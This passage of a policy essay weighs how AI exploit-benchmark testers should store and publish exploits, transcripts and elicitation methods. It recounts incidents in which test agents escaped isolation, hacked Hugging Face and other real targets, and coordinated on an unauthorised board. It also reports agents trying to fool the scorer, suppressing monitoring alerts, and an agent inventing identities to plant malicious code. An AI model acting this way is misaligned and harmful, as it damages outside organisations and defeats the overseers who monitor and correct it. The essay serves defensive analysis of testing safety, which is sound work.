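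A transcript's usefulness to an attacker is harder to judge than a write-up's, because a transcript contains everything the model tried, not only what a writer chose to include. Most transcripts will be of little interest to a skilled attacker, but one might contain something like the CVE-2023-6702 technique. A developer might also use successful transcripts to train another model.

The harness ranks high for a similar reason. Lee and Brumley designed their grader to suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and they point out that developers increasingly use benchmarks for this. A model that trains on 41 old bugs should get better at exploiting new ones. Defenders would benefit from such a model too, and few criminals could afford to train one. The software around the model also affects cost. GPT-5.5 averaged about $10 a run in OpenAI's agent software, compared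 with $51 in Lee and Brumley's standard set-up.

An elicitation method gets a model to do more of what it is capable of. It is easy to copy, costs little to use and does not depend on a particular bug. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* is a good test of the ranking because Kang and colleagues withheld their exploits but published their elicitation method and promised to release the code.

The experiment tested two open-weight models on the 21 ExploitBench bugs that Mythos Preview had fully exploited. When each run ended the first time the model stopped, neither model managed to use any of the bugs to run its own code. With the new method and up to 2,000 turns, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so with two bugs and MiMo-V2.6-Pro with five. The average run cost about $3 with DeepSeek's model and $15 with MiMo. MiMo's overall score was also higher than GPT-5.5's score in 300 turns.

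Kang and colleagues withheld their exploits, which are less reusable than their method on this ranking. The exploits attack V8 bugs that automatic updates have removed from most browsers, while the method improves models that anyone can download. But much of that improvement did not come from the new part of the method. The table gives the share of ExploitBench capabilities that each model reached on the 21 bugs.

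| Model | Run ends at first stop | Model told to continue, with summaries | Full new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.3% | 49.1% | 51.8% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 32.4% | 53.3% | 67.0% |

Telling a model to carry on is an obvious thing to try, and Lee and Brumley had already published a version of it. The new part added less than three percentage points for DeepSeek's model, so publishing it probably helped attackers who use that model very little. It added nearly 14 points for MiMo, where the benefit to attackers is harder to dismiss. The method has been tested only on V8, so its value for other software is uncertain.

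Testers also have good reason to want the method. A test that ends when the model first gives up makes the model look safer than it is, and other researchers can't correct for this unless someone explains how. Publishing the method may well have been the right decision. But the patches that Kang and colleagues mention in their ethics statement don't affect the risk from an elicitation method.

The ranking considers only how reusable each artifact is. A crash input for a bug that a vendor fixed yesterday may do more harm this week than any elicitation method, because nearly every affected machine is still unpatched. As the patch spreads, the artifacts near the bottom of the table make up more of the remaining risk.

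### How quickly can defenders retire a technique?

Many security researchers would reply that defenders need to see techniques to build mitigations against them. Xiao and colleagues recommend mitigations that "retire whole exploit classes at once", along with rewriting critical software in languages that prevent most memory errors.

Google's kernelCTF reward program includes a target that runs experimental mitigations. Google updates this target less often than the others so that researchers can attack it with more n-days, and pays only for exploits that clearly get past the mitigations. Participants have to publish their exploits to collect the reward, and Google recommends that they wait until 30 days after the bug is disclosed to do so.

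The best-known result came from the scheme's predecessor, where Google (2023) found that 60% of the past year's submissions exploited io_uring, a fairly new part of the kernel that speeds up reading and writing data. Every submission that got past the experimental mitigations used an io_uring bug. Google had paid about $1 million for these io_uring exploits and decided to let only trusted components use the feature. Phoronix's *Google Limiting IO_uring Use Due To Security Vulnerabilities* reports that Google disabled it in ChromeOS and blocked Android apps from using it. This protected Google's users from many io_uring bugs that nobody had found yet.

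Google acted quickly, on about a year of evidence, but it could only change its own products. Red Hat's version of Linux turns io_uring off by default, while Ubuntu leaves it on, according to *io_uring Reads Your Files and Opens Sockets Without Calling the Syscalls*, a post on the little-known security site trackr.live.

It was also an unusually easy case, because most programs don't need io_uring. Techniques that rely on older, more widely used features are harder to retire. In 2022 Google reported that every submission had used the kernel's message queues, which pass data between programs, to reveal protected memory. One of Anthropic's walkthroughs, which attacks bugs fixed in the autumn of 2024, also relies on message queues, though for a different step. The feature was therefore still useful to attackers more than two years after Google's report.

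AI could speed up both defenders and attackers. The security firm Nebusec says in *From a Netfilter Bug to kernelCTF* (2026) that its AI system has already produced several winning kernelCTF entries, which gives Google more examples to learn from. But Anthropic expects models to weaken mitigations that mainly make exploitation tedious, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly. It expects hard barriers to hold up better. If that is right, some published techniques will become more useful to attackers before defenders can block them.

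Even a good mitigation has its own patch gap. Someone has to design it, software makers have to adopt it, and owners have to install the new version, which many old firewalls and medical devices will never receive. But the Metasploit study found attackers using newly published exploits within a day. Publishing a known technique changes little for attackers or defenders, but publishing a new one probably helps attackers for the months or years before mitigations are in place.

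## Can running the test cause harm even if nothing is published?

An exploit test can harm outsiders even if the tester publishes nothing. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an n-day test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then found break-ins or attempted attacks in their own security tests. Testers also accumulate working exploits, which someone could steal.

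### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to turn crash inputs for patched bugs into exploits. Most of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents had exploited previously unknown flaws to reach the internet by 8 July, and that they broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys. They went from controlling one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

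OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, study the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

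Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI discovered its part in the intrusion only on 20 July, after an alert about other activity on its systems, and announced it a day later. The company had missed earlier chances to act. An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run, but OpenAI says the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

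The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the only customer assets the agents accessed at Hugging Face were solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. The agents also used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on other services.

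On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, arguing that it created a public nuisance under state law by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. The state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on these allegations.

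### Why the patches did not help

Every bug that ExploitGym assigned already had a fix, but the agents caused harm through other flaws. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) counted at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in the attack. Requiring tested bugs to be at least a year old would have made no difference, because agents on the open internet could reach many systems regardless of which bug they had been assigned.

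OpenAI also had a patch gap. On 19 July, agents found that one of its machines ran a version of Linux with a recently disclosed bug. They downloaded a public exploit, adapted it and took control of the machine. OpenAI says the takeover played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The takeover is still direct evidence that AI agents can use a published exploit within a real network.

OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of starting their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret answer to any task. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

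### Could any demanding test have done this?

In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos calls the incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story". *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) also describes a failure of containment, but adds that it demonstrated offensive ability. On this view, OpenAI's isolation and the models' behaviour were at fault, and n-day testing was incidental.

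There is good evidence that running the test can cause harm even if nothing is published. A model can start breaking rules without being told to attack anything. The first warning signs came in May, from ordinary training tasks. One agent tried to get around network restrictions because it could not open the linked files it needed to complete a spreadsheet. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet, and some had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials.

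Impossible tasks seem to have been a major cause in both settings. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

N-day benchmarks are especially likely to contain impossible tasks. Their builders usually start with bugs that can crash a program, and there may be no proof that each bug can be exploited. The surest way to prove it is to write the exploit, which gives the tester another exploit to protect.

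ExploitGym also prompts agents to break into software, which makes it harder for them to tell where the permitted attack ends. Among the agents that recognised Hugging Face was out of bounds, some refused to take part and others joined anyway. OpenAI did not publish its exact prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so outsiders cannot judge how clearly it set the limits.

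A test of maximum hacking ability, unlike an ordinary office task, usually cannot run with all of a model's safeguards on. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. That tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and standing instructions. The harness and instructions are separate from the filters that block attack code, so testers may be able to keep some protection without blocking the test. OpenAI did not say how much keeping them would lower the exploit scores.

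Models also score higher on exploit tests when they run longer. OpenAI found that agents using an exceptionally large amount of reasoning drove the incident. Shorter runs would reduce the risk but, like Wang and colleagues' two-hour limit, would underestimate the strongest models' capabilities.

Finally, an n-day task, like many tests of AI agents, has a hidden answer. The internet is particularly useful for finding it because other people may have published the bug report or an exploit. When the agents got online on 8 July, they first opened an open-source project's public bug tracker.

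Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes security tests as "unusually likely" to produce this kind of behaviour. These tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times. They also test the same skill an agent needs to break out. Epoch AI argued after the event that benchmark results available beforehand, including those from ExploitGym, had already shown that the models could probably carry out such an attack.

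Blaming the containment failure does not make exploit testing low-hazard, because these tests put unusual strain on containment. The objection is stronger as a defence of using n-days rather than zero-days. A zero-day test would carry the same dangers while it ran, and its targets would also be unpatched.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped its active ExploitGym runs after the alert on 19 July and then blocked the benchmark. By 25 July it had stopped all work with the research model. It also paused a form of training for its latest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

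OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests that let strong models use tools. It had this kind of monitoring before July but did not apply it to the tests involved. OpenAI estimates that the current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company also says it is strengthening isolation and is training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible.

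That estimate may be too optimistic because it comes from rerunning an improved monitor on an attack OpenAI already understood. According to Boone's account of the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

### What other testers found

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

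These were capture-the-flag exercises rather than n-day tests. In such exercises, a model has to find a secret in a fictional company's network. The testing firm Irregular built the environments. The prompts said there was no internet access, but someone had left it open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.

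Anthropic first said that the models had reasonably mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation, but it later partly withdrew this explanation. In a follow-up assessment, it concluded that the models had dismissed considerable evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The company had also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. After finding it, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It now uses a monitor that blocks escape attempts during a test and has asked outside testers to adopt stricter isolation and to state which targets are allowed.

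On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models, too, had attacked a real website in one of Irregular's tests. OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside testers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says one incident involved several of its customers and calls for shared standards on internet access.

AISI had turned on internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. One agent invented identities to try to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It has since added real-time monitoring to its plans and started auditing its past tests.

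Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, or about one in five of its 43 attempts. In Anthropic's first review, the rate was about one in 23,500. The samples are very different because AISI gave every agent internet access and a hard task, while Anthropic searched a broad collection of tests. Even at the lower rate, a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests could expect several such runs.

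### A growing store of exploits

Successful n-day tests produce working exploits, which could be stolen. Most of the exploits from ExploitGym would be of limited use to a thief because they attack old software with the main mitigations turned off. A collection of exploits for recently patched vulnerabilities would be more useful, especially if it included exploits that attackers' own models could not yet produce.

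The age of individual exploits is a poor guide to the danger of a store that testers keep adding to. If a tester adds 20 new exploits a month and each stays valuable for seven months, the store will hold about 140 valuable exploits from the seventh month on, even as the older ones become harmless.

Some of the vulnerabilities in the test's results may be zero-days rather than n-days. Epoch AI quotes Irregular's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices during another benchmark. The theft of the NSA's tools before WannaCry shows that even a spy agency can lose control of its exploits.

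During the Hugging Face incident, agents stole benchmark material by copying a private CyberGym archive and putting it, encrypted, in a public dataset. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied a few rows of private data into a public dataset. There is no sign that criminals used any of this, but it shows that a private account on a shared platform may not protect test material.

Material left over from one test can also help the next model tested. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found keys and code from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access to an internal service. AISI also saw later agents reuse accounts and material that an earlier agent had left online. If testers don't clean up between runs, one agent may continue where another stopped.

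Testers have said much less about how they store exploits than about how they isolate tests. Anthropic runs the security tests it reviewed on separate infrastructure, with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. OpenAI moved the research model's weights to restricted storage. Neither measure shows how long a company keeps the exploits or how many employees can read them. Heldt and colleagues, who tested models on unpatched flaws, withheld their private test inputs and replaced the software's names with labels. This limits what readers learn but does not protect the researchers' own copies.

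Deleting everything after a test would remove most of the storage risk, but it would also destroy evidence. Anthropic found its January incident in August only because it had kept the transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues needed more than a thousand transcripts to correct the account of why the agents attacked. Testers have less need to keep a finished exploit, since they can record that it worked and delete the code. But the transcript may contain the same code, so deleting only the exploit file does little to reduce the risk.

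## What handling and publication rules follow?

Most teams that test AI models on n-days already withhold some material, but they differ in what they withhold and which event starts the waiting period. The evidence supports basing the rules on who is still exposed and how much work an artifact would save an attacker. The patch date helps in assessing both but is not enough on its own.

### Current practice

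| Who | Published | Kept back | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox test | Counts, success rates and times | Exploits | Fix public for at least 90 days |
| Carlini and colleagues, old Linux bugs | Two full walkthroughs | The other exploits | Patched for over a year |
| Carlini and colleagues, unknown flaws | Hashes | Reports and exploits | At most 135 days after reporting the flaw |
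| Wang and colleagues, ExploitGym | Results for individual tasks | Material on unknown flaws and techniques | Until a patch is out or 90 days pass |
| Lee and Brumley, ExploitBench | Code, containers, public models' transcripts | Mythos Preview's transcripts | Patch available |
| Wijayadi and colleagues, CyberBinGym | Scores and accounts of some exploits | Transcripts and exploits, for audit | Historical bugs |
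| Kang and colleagues, *Stopping Is Not the Limit* | Scores and method, with code promised | Exploits | Patch available |
| Google's Project Zero | Full technical details | Nothing after the delay | 30 days after a patch that arrives within 90 days |

The 90 days in the Firefox test start when Mozilla publishes the corrected source code. The release containing the fix follows a median of 19 days later, which leaves users only about 71 days to install it. The newest Firefox version in the test had been out for 76 days when Xiao and colleagues published. They stated the 90-day minimum only for Firefox, although the Windows bugs were also about four months old by then.

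Anthropic gave the one-year figure as a reason for publishing two walkthroughs and has not presented it as a general rule. Linux developers fixed the bugs covered in the walkthroughs in October and November 2024, so the patches were about a year and a half old when the walkthroughs appeared.

ExploitBench contains much newer bugs. Kang and colleagues' task list includes three with 2026 CVE numbers, so these had probably been public for less than five months when the benchmark came out in mid-May. Mythos Preview fully exploited one of them. Chrome updates itself, but Cheng and colleagues point out that V8 also runs in server software and in desktop programs such as Slack and Discord. Those products get V8 fixes through their own updates, so Chrome's patching speed alone is a poor guide to how many copies of V8 are still vulnerable.

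ExploitGym allows material on unknown flaws to be released once a patch is available or 90 days have passed. But the day a patch becomes available is the first day of the patch gap, when almost every user is still exposed, and after 90 days there may be no patch at all. The same condition applies to new techniques, which a patch for one bug usually doesn't stop.

Fang, Bindu and colleagues had already made such a choice two years earlier, when they tested GPT-4 on 15 disclosed bugs for *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024). OpenAI asked them not to publish their prompts, so they left that part of their method out of the paper and offered it only on request. Kang and colleagues instead published their method and withheld the exploits.

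A release can follow a website's rules and still be unsafe. GitHub, where many researchers post exploit code, revised its policy in 2021 after removing an exploit for newly patched flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server. The policy allows exploit code for research but bans using the site to support attacks that cause technical harm. GitHub therefore mostly reacts to abuse after publication, when attackers may already have copies.

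### What a hash commitment proves

A hash commitment lets a researcher keep a document private now and prove later that they had it. The researcher uses a hash function to compute a short fingerprint of the document and publishes that fingerprint. It is impractical to recover the document from the fingerprint or to make a different document with the same fingerprint. When the researcher publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

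In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues published 15 of these hashes for reports and exploits on flaws, most of which had no patch. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document once the disclosure process was over, at most 90 plus 45 days after they reported the flaw to the software's maker.

The hash shows that the file existed but not that it contains a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could even be empty. Readers have to wait for the release or rely on someone who has seen the file. If a document is short, an attacker could hash thousands of guesses, such as product names and types of flaw, and see whether one matches. Adding a long random string to the document prevents this.

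An n-day tester could use the same commitment method to publish a score immediately and the exploit behind it later. The tester would have to keep the exploit until then, which conflicts with the advice to delete exploits. A commitment is therefore worth making only for the few exploits that outsiders will need to check.

### What to ask instead of "is it patched?"

Each question below helps to estimate one or two terms in the measure of added harm.

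| Question | Term | Answer that suggests more harm |
|---|---|---|
| How many systems lack the fix, and can their owners get it? | Exposed systems | Many, or no fix is coming |
| Does the exploit work with default settings? | Exposed systems | Yes |
| Can an attacker reach the flaw over the internet without an account? | Chance of use | Yes |
| Is the bug in a known-exploited catalog, and when was the last known attack? | Chance of use | Listed, with recent attacks |
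| Does the artifact teach a method that works on other bugs? | Exposed systems and saving | Yes, and the method is not public |
| What kind of artifact is it, and could attackers easily make their own? | Saving | A finished exploit that they could not |

These questions overlap with the criteria in CISA's directive BOD 26-04, which helps agencies decide what to patch first. The main new question is how much work the artifact saves, since agencies already have to assume that attackers will try to build an exploit.

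Exposure is the hardest term to measure. For some internet-facing products, companies scan for machines that still run a vulnerable version, as VulnCheck does for newly exploited bugs. These scans miss browsers and most computers inside company networks, so testers may need update figures from the software's maker. If neither source has figures, testers should assume exposure is high for any product without automatic updates.

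A catalog listing raises the chance that an exploit will be used, but it also shows that at least one attacker already has one. If a reliable exploit is public, another copy may save attackers almost no work, but if only one spy agency has it, a public copy could help every other attacker. The tester should look for a working public exploit before deciding which situation applies. It makes sense to check VulnCheck's catalog as well as CISA's, because CISA's lists far fewer bugs.

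One term close to zero can justify publication, but the tester needs good evidence that it is that low. For example, a tester who argues that few people still run the vulnerable version should give a count, because the patch's age is weak evidence.

Testers can also reduce the harm before a test begins by choosing the bug carefully. They can often use many different bugs to measure the same skill, such as exploiting a certain kind of memory error, so they should pick one that few people are still exposed to. A recent bug is worth the extra risk mainly when testers need to rule out memorisation or measure how fast a model can write an exploit from a new patch.

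### Running the test

The rules for running a test should be the same whether the bug is one day or five years old, because the July 2026 agents did their damage through flaws other than those being tested. The tester should assume the model will look for a way around the task.

Lee and Brumley audited 615 runs and found 19 serious cases in which agents inspected the grader's environment or tried to gain extra permissions, and two in which agents tried to write outside their assigned folder. The container blocked all 21 attempts. An audit like this is useful even when every attempt fails, because it shows which barriers agents try to get past.

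The safest default is to give agents no internet access. Testers often allow a proxy so that agents can download tools, but testers can usually install those tools beforehand. ExploitBench fixes every software dependency to a particular date so that other researchers can rebuild the same environment years later. A complete environment like this would also reduce the need for a live connection.

The instructions should name the permitted target and tell the model to stop if the task seems impossible or broken. A team using ExploitGym could start with tasks solved in at least one run, which would leave out the impossible ones that seem to have contributed to the July incident. But this set would understate what a stronger model can do, so the team would still need some unsolved tasks, preferably under closer monitoring.

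Someone also needs the authority to stop a run immediately. If staff see unexpected network traffic, they should pause the run and find out what happened before restarting it.

### Keeping what the test produces

Each finished exploit should have an owner, a short list of people who can open it, and a deletion date. Transcripts should have the same protection, since they often contain the exploit. Testers should store both away from the machines that run the next test, because later agents have reused material that earlier ones left behind.

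The grader's design affects how much a team must keep. ExploitBench's grader returns only a yes or no for each of the 16 capabilities, so a tester can save that result and delete the code. In ExploitGym, another AI model reads the whole transcript to judge whether the exploit used the assigned bug. If the team deletes the transcript, nobody can check that judgement. Wijayadi and colleagues kept their transcripts and submitted artifacts for the same reason.

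A reasonable compromise is to delete finished exploits soon after grading and keep encrypted transcripts for a fixed period, such as a year. A team that finds a problem can still investigate it, and the store of working exploits does not grow indefinitely. Teams that have committed to a file by its hash should keep the file until they release it.

### Publishing

The type of artifact should decide the default.

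| Artifact | Default |
|---|---|
| Total scores, times and costs | Publish at once |
| Results for named bugs | Wait until most exposed systems have the fix |
| Crash input | Publish if it is already public, and otherwise wait as for named results |
| Exploit | Share privately, and publish only if exposure is very low or an equally good exploit is public |
| Write-up | Publish after checking it for new techniques and removing details that readers do not need |
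| Transcript | Withhold until someone has checked it for other flaws and new techniques |
| Harness | Publish without exploits, using bugs that few systems still have |
| Elicitation method | Publish if evaluators need it, whatever the patch date |

Test results that name specific bugs can be sensitive even when no exploit code is published. Xiao and colleagues reported only totals, so they did not name the Windows bug that Mythos Preview exploited despite Microsoft's low rating. If they had named it in the week of the patch, attackers would have learned that it was worth their time, while owners who trusted the rating might still have been putting off the update.

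The waiting period should start when the fix reaches users. For a browser that updates itself, 90 days from the release is probably long enough to wait before publishing results and crash inputs. For software that owners update by hand, a fixed number of days is a poor guide, and the tester should look for evidence of how many systems remain vulnerable. If no update is coming, waiting will not help much.

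A harness needs its own release decision because it can be useful long after its bugs are harmless. Cheng and colleagues released the harness and dataset for SCONE-bench, which tests attacks on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. The updated test uses 12 contracts that thieves had already attacked in real life. Mythos Preview exploited all of them in simulation, for a total of $35 million. The dataset gives attackers little help because the thefts have already happened, but someone could probably adapt the harness to search contracts that still hold money. Defenders could use it for the same purpose, and a capable attacker could write something similar, so releasing the harness was reasonable.

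### When the test finds an unknown flaw

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws the company finds in open-source software, and in closed-source software it has permission to study. A policy like this works well for a deliberate search. In an n-day test nobody is looking for new flaws, so the tester first has to notice that the model has found one.

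If a run succeeds without using the assigned bug, the team should check whether the flaw it used still exists in the current version of the software. Until that check is finished, the team should withhold the transcript, the exploit and the result for that task. If the flaw still exists, the team should report it to the software's maker with a way to reproduce it.

Checking reports takes time, but a model can help sort them. Carlini and colleagues had outside experts review 198 of Mythos Preview's reports, and the experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. A small team could probably let the model rank its findings and have people check the most serious first.

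A tester who published these flaws automatically after the 90-day limit could expose a lot of software that nobody has fixed. According to Openwall (2026), Anthropic's public dashboard showed on 22 May that the company had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629. Even if all 629 were among the first 1,596, 967 of that group would still have had no known patch after more than five months, minus any reports that Anthropic withdrew.

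If the deadline passes without a patch, the tester can warn users that a flaw exists and suggest how to reduce the risk, without publishing the exploit. This keeps some pressure on the maker. Once a patch comes out, the flaw becomes an n-day, but almost everyone is still exposed, so the tester should apply the publication rules from the start.

### Three cases

The examples below use invented numbers to show how much a year's delay changes the product in three cases. They assume attackers can already build the Linux and device exploits with open-weight models, so a published copy mostly saves them set-up time. Those models can't build the browser exploit at first.

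| Bug | Exposed systems, now and in a year | Chance of use | Saving, now and in a year | Product, now and in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Linux bug | 10,000 and 8,000 | 1% | 20% and 20% | 20 and 16 |
| Unreleased browser fix | 200 million and 200,000 | 10% | 90% and 20% | 18 million and 4,000 |
| Unsupported device | 50,000 and 45,000 | 50% | 20% and 20% | 5,000 and 4,500 |

#### A two-year-old Linux bug that needs a special permission

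The two bugs in Anthropic's walkthroughs are now about two years old. To exploit them, an attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine and have permission to administer network settings. If the bug is in neither catalog and the exploit uses only known techniques, all three terms are fairly low.

The tester should still check the claim about the permission. Wang and colleagues describe user namespaces, a Linux feature that can let an ordinary program gain extra powers in the kernel and reach more of its code. Some systems allow every user to do this and others restrict it, so a permission that looks unusual may be easy to get on some machines. The number of exposed systems depends on how many allow this.

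If most of the remaining machines restrict the feature, publishing a write-up is reasonable. The tester could leave out the complete code, which adds some risk and explains little. If the technique is not publicly known, the tester should first show it privately to the kernel's developers and wait while they look for a mitigation, because it could work on Linux bugs that need no special permission.

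#### A browser bug fixed in the source code but not yet released

This bug counts as patched under ExploitGym's rule, which requires only a fix in the maker's source code. But every ordinary user is still vulnerable, and the Firefox tests suggest that a model could finish an exploit well before the fix is released.

The best choice is to wait for the release before testing. If the team has a good reason to test earlier, such as measuring the patch gap, it should work offline, limit access to a few people and publish nothing that identifies the bug. It should also tell the browser's maker as soon as the model succeeds. Mozilla can ship an urgent fix outside its normal schedule, and a working exploit is a good reason to do so.

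After the release, automatic updates quickly reduce the number of exposed systems. Mozilla has moved its smaller releases from monthly to roughly weekly, which should shorten the wait for future fixes. The tester could publish totals immediately and named results about 90 days after the release. For a bug in V8, the tester should first check whether other programs that contain V8 have updated. The tester could withhold the exploit itself until attackers can build it with an open-weight model.

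#### A remote bug in an unsupported network device

Suppose a firewall maker fixed a bug in its newer models but did not update an old one. Attackers can reach the old firewall over the internet and already use the bug, so the bug is listed in a catalog of exploited bugs. Some owners will keep the firewall until it breaks. In the invented example, a year's delay reduces the product by only a tenth.

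Testers should avoid this bug unless they are studying this kind of device. Any test should use a copy of the device's software on an isolated network, because an agent that reached the internet would find many real targets. Testers should not publish a working exploit, the transcript or a detailed write-up, even years later.

If a reliable exploit were already public, the case for secrecy would be weaker, since another copy might save attackers no effort. There would also be little reason to publish another. The tester can refer to the bug by its CVE number, report the score and send anything useful for detecting attacks to security companies and CISA. Owners mainly need to know that they should replace the device.

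### What withholding costs researchers

Other scientists cannot check a result properly if they see only a total, but they can do a lot with a partial release. Kang and colleagues used ExploitBench's public code to study models that stop early, and they used the published results for each bug to pick the 21 that Mythos Preview had exploited. Their main experiments cost about $4,700 in model charges. They did not need Mythos Preview's exploits or transcripts.

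Wijayadi and colleagues found 41 tasks that appear in both their benchmark, CyberBinGym, and ExploitGym's public results. Agents obtained the secret in 18 of these tasks in ExploitGym and in nine in CyberBinGym. By comparing individual runs, the team saw where its own agents got stuck, and concluded that ExploitGym's source code and crash inputs probably made the work easier. Total scores alone would not have allowed this comparison.

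This is a good reason to publish results for individual tasks once exposure is low, and to release a harness when its bugs are old. It is a weaker reason to publish exploits. Researchers could use them to check whether the grader was right, but a few trusted outsiders can do that.

Withholding leaves some questions that the public cannot settle. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models on ExploitBench and gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Lee and Brumley write in their ethics statement that Anthropic only supplied credits and had no part in the measurements. The two accounts may refer to different rounds of tests, or one may be loosely worded. Either way, readers cannot examine the Mythos Preview transcripts.

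Schneier (2026) similarly objects, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic asks people to trust it about its search for unknown flaws while refusing to release the details. He also disputes that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. Anthropic has a strong reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but it also benefits commercially when people believe its claims. It has less reason to keep details of old n-days secret.

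Vetted access can meet part of this objection. A scheme like OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes could give approved researchers the exploits and transcripts behind a published score. An independent institute should choose the researchers, since a developer could favour those unlikely to criticise it. Each extra copy raises the risk of a leak, so the researchers could examine the files on the tester's computers without downloading them.

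Smaller security teams may not qualify for such a scheme. Testers can still help them by publishing detection rules and mitigation advice, but should check that the rules do not reveal the whole exploit. These teams will often know less than they would with the full code, which is a real drawback of withholding it.

### Has Anthropic's ledger stalled?

Delayed release works only if the release eventually happens. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard has a ledger of hash commitments for the flaws the company has found. According to *About this dashboard*, Anthropic lists a flaw's public identifiers once the disclosure window has closed and the organisation that assigned them has published the record.

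In its report on the first half of 2026, VulnCheck called this ledger stalled. It had stayed at 1,611 entries since its launch in May, and more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadline without an update. In an earlier analysis, VulnCheck also found that the FreeBSD flaw Anthropic had described publicly in April was missing from the ledger.

The ledger has since grown, so the claim that nothing was being added is out of date. About five months after the project began, the categories in a later VulnCheck count added up to 2,736 entries, including 202 fixed flaws and 245 withdrawn ones. The dashboard's November figures are higher still.

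The ledger's growth does not fully resolve the complaint, because a ledger can gain thousands of new hashes while the details behind old ones stay hidden past their deadlines. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in getting these details, but its point about deadlines is sound. Readers need to see how many commitments are due, how many of those Anthropic has revealed, and why the others are late.

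An n-day tester has less excuse for delaying publication because a fix already exists, while Anthropic may have to wait for a volunteer to fix an unknown flaw. The tester can choose a release date and give a copy of the file to an outside institute, which would then have to publish it on that date or explain why it should stay private. If many systems are still exposed by then, the institute could confirm that the exploit works and set a new date.

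### Do delays matter if exploits are cheap?

Someone could reasonably argue that waiting months to publish an exploit is pointless when a model can rebuild it cheaply.

The argument is sound for an exploit that a widely available model can build reliably. Attackers and researchers can both rebuild such an exploit, so publishing it saves either group little work. So there is no strong reason to publish the code, and no reason to spend much effort protecting it once few systems remain exposed.

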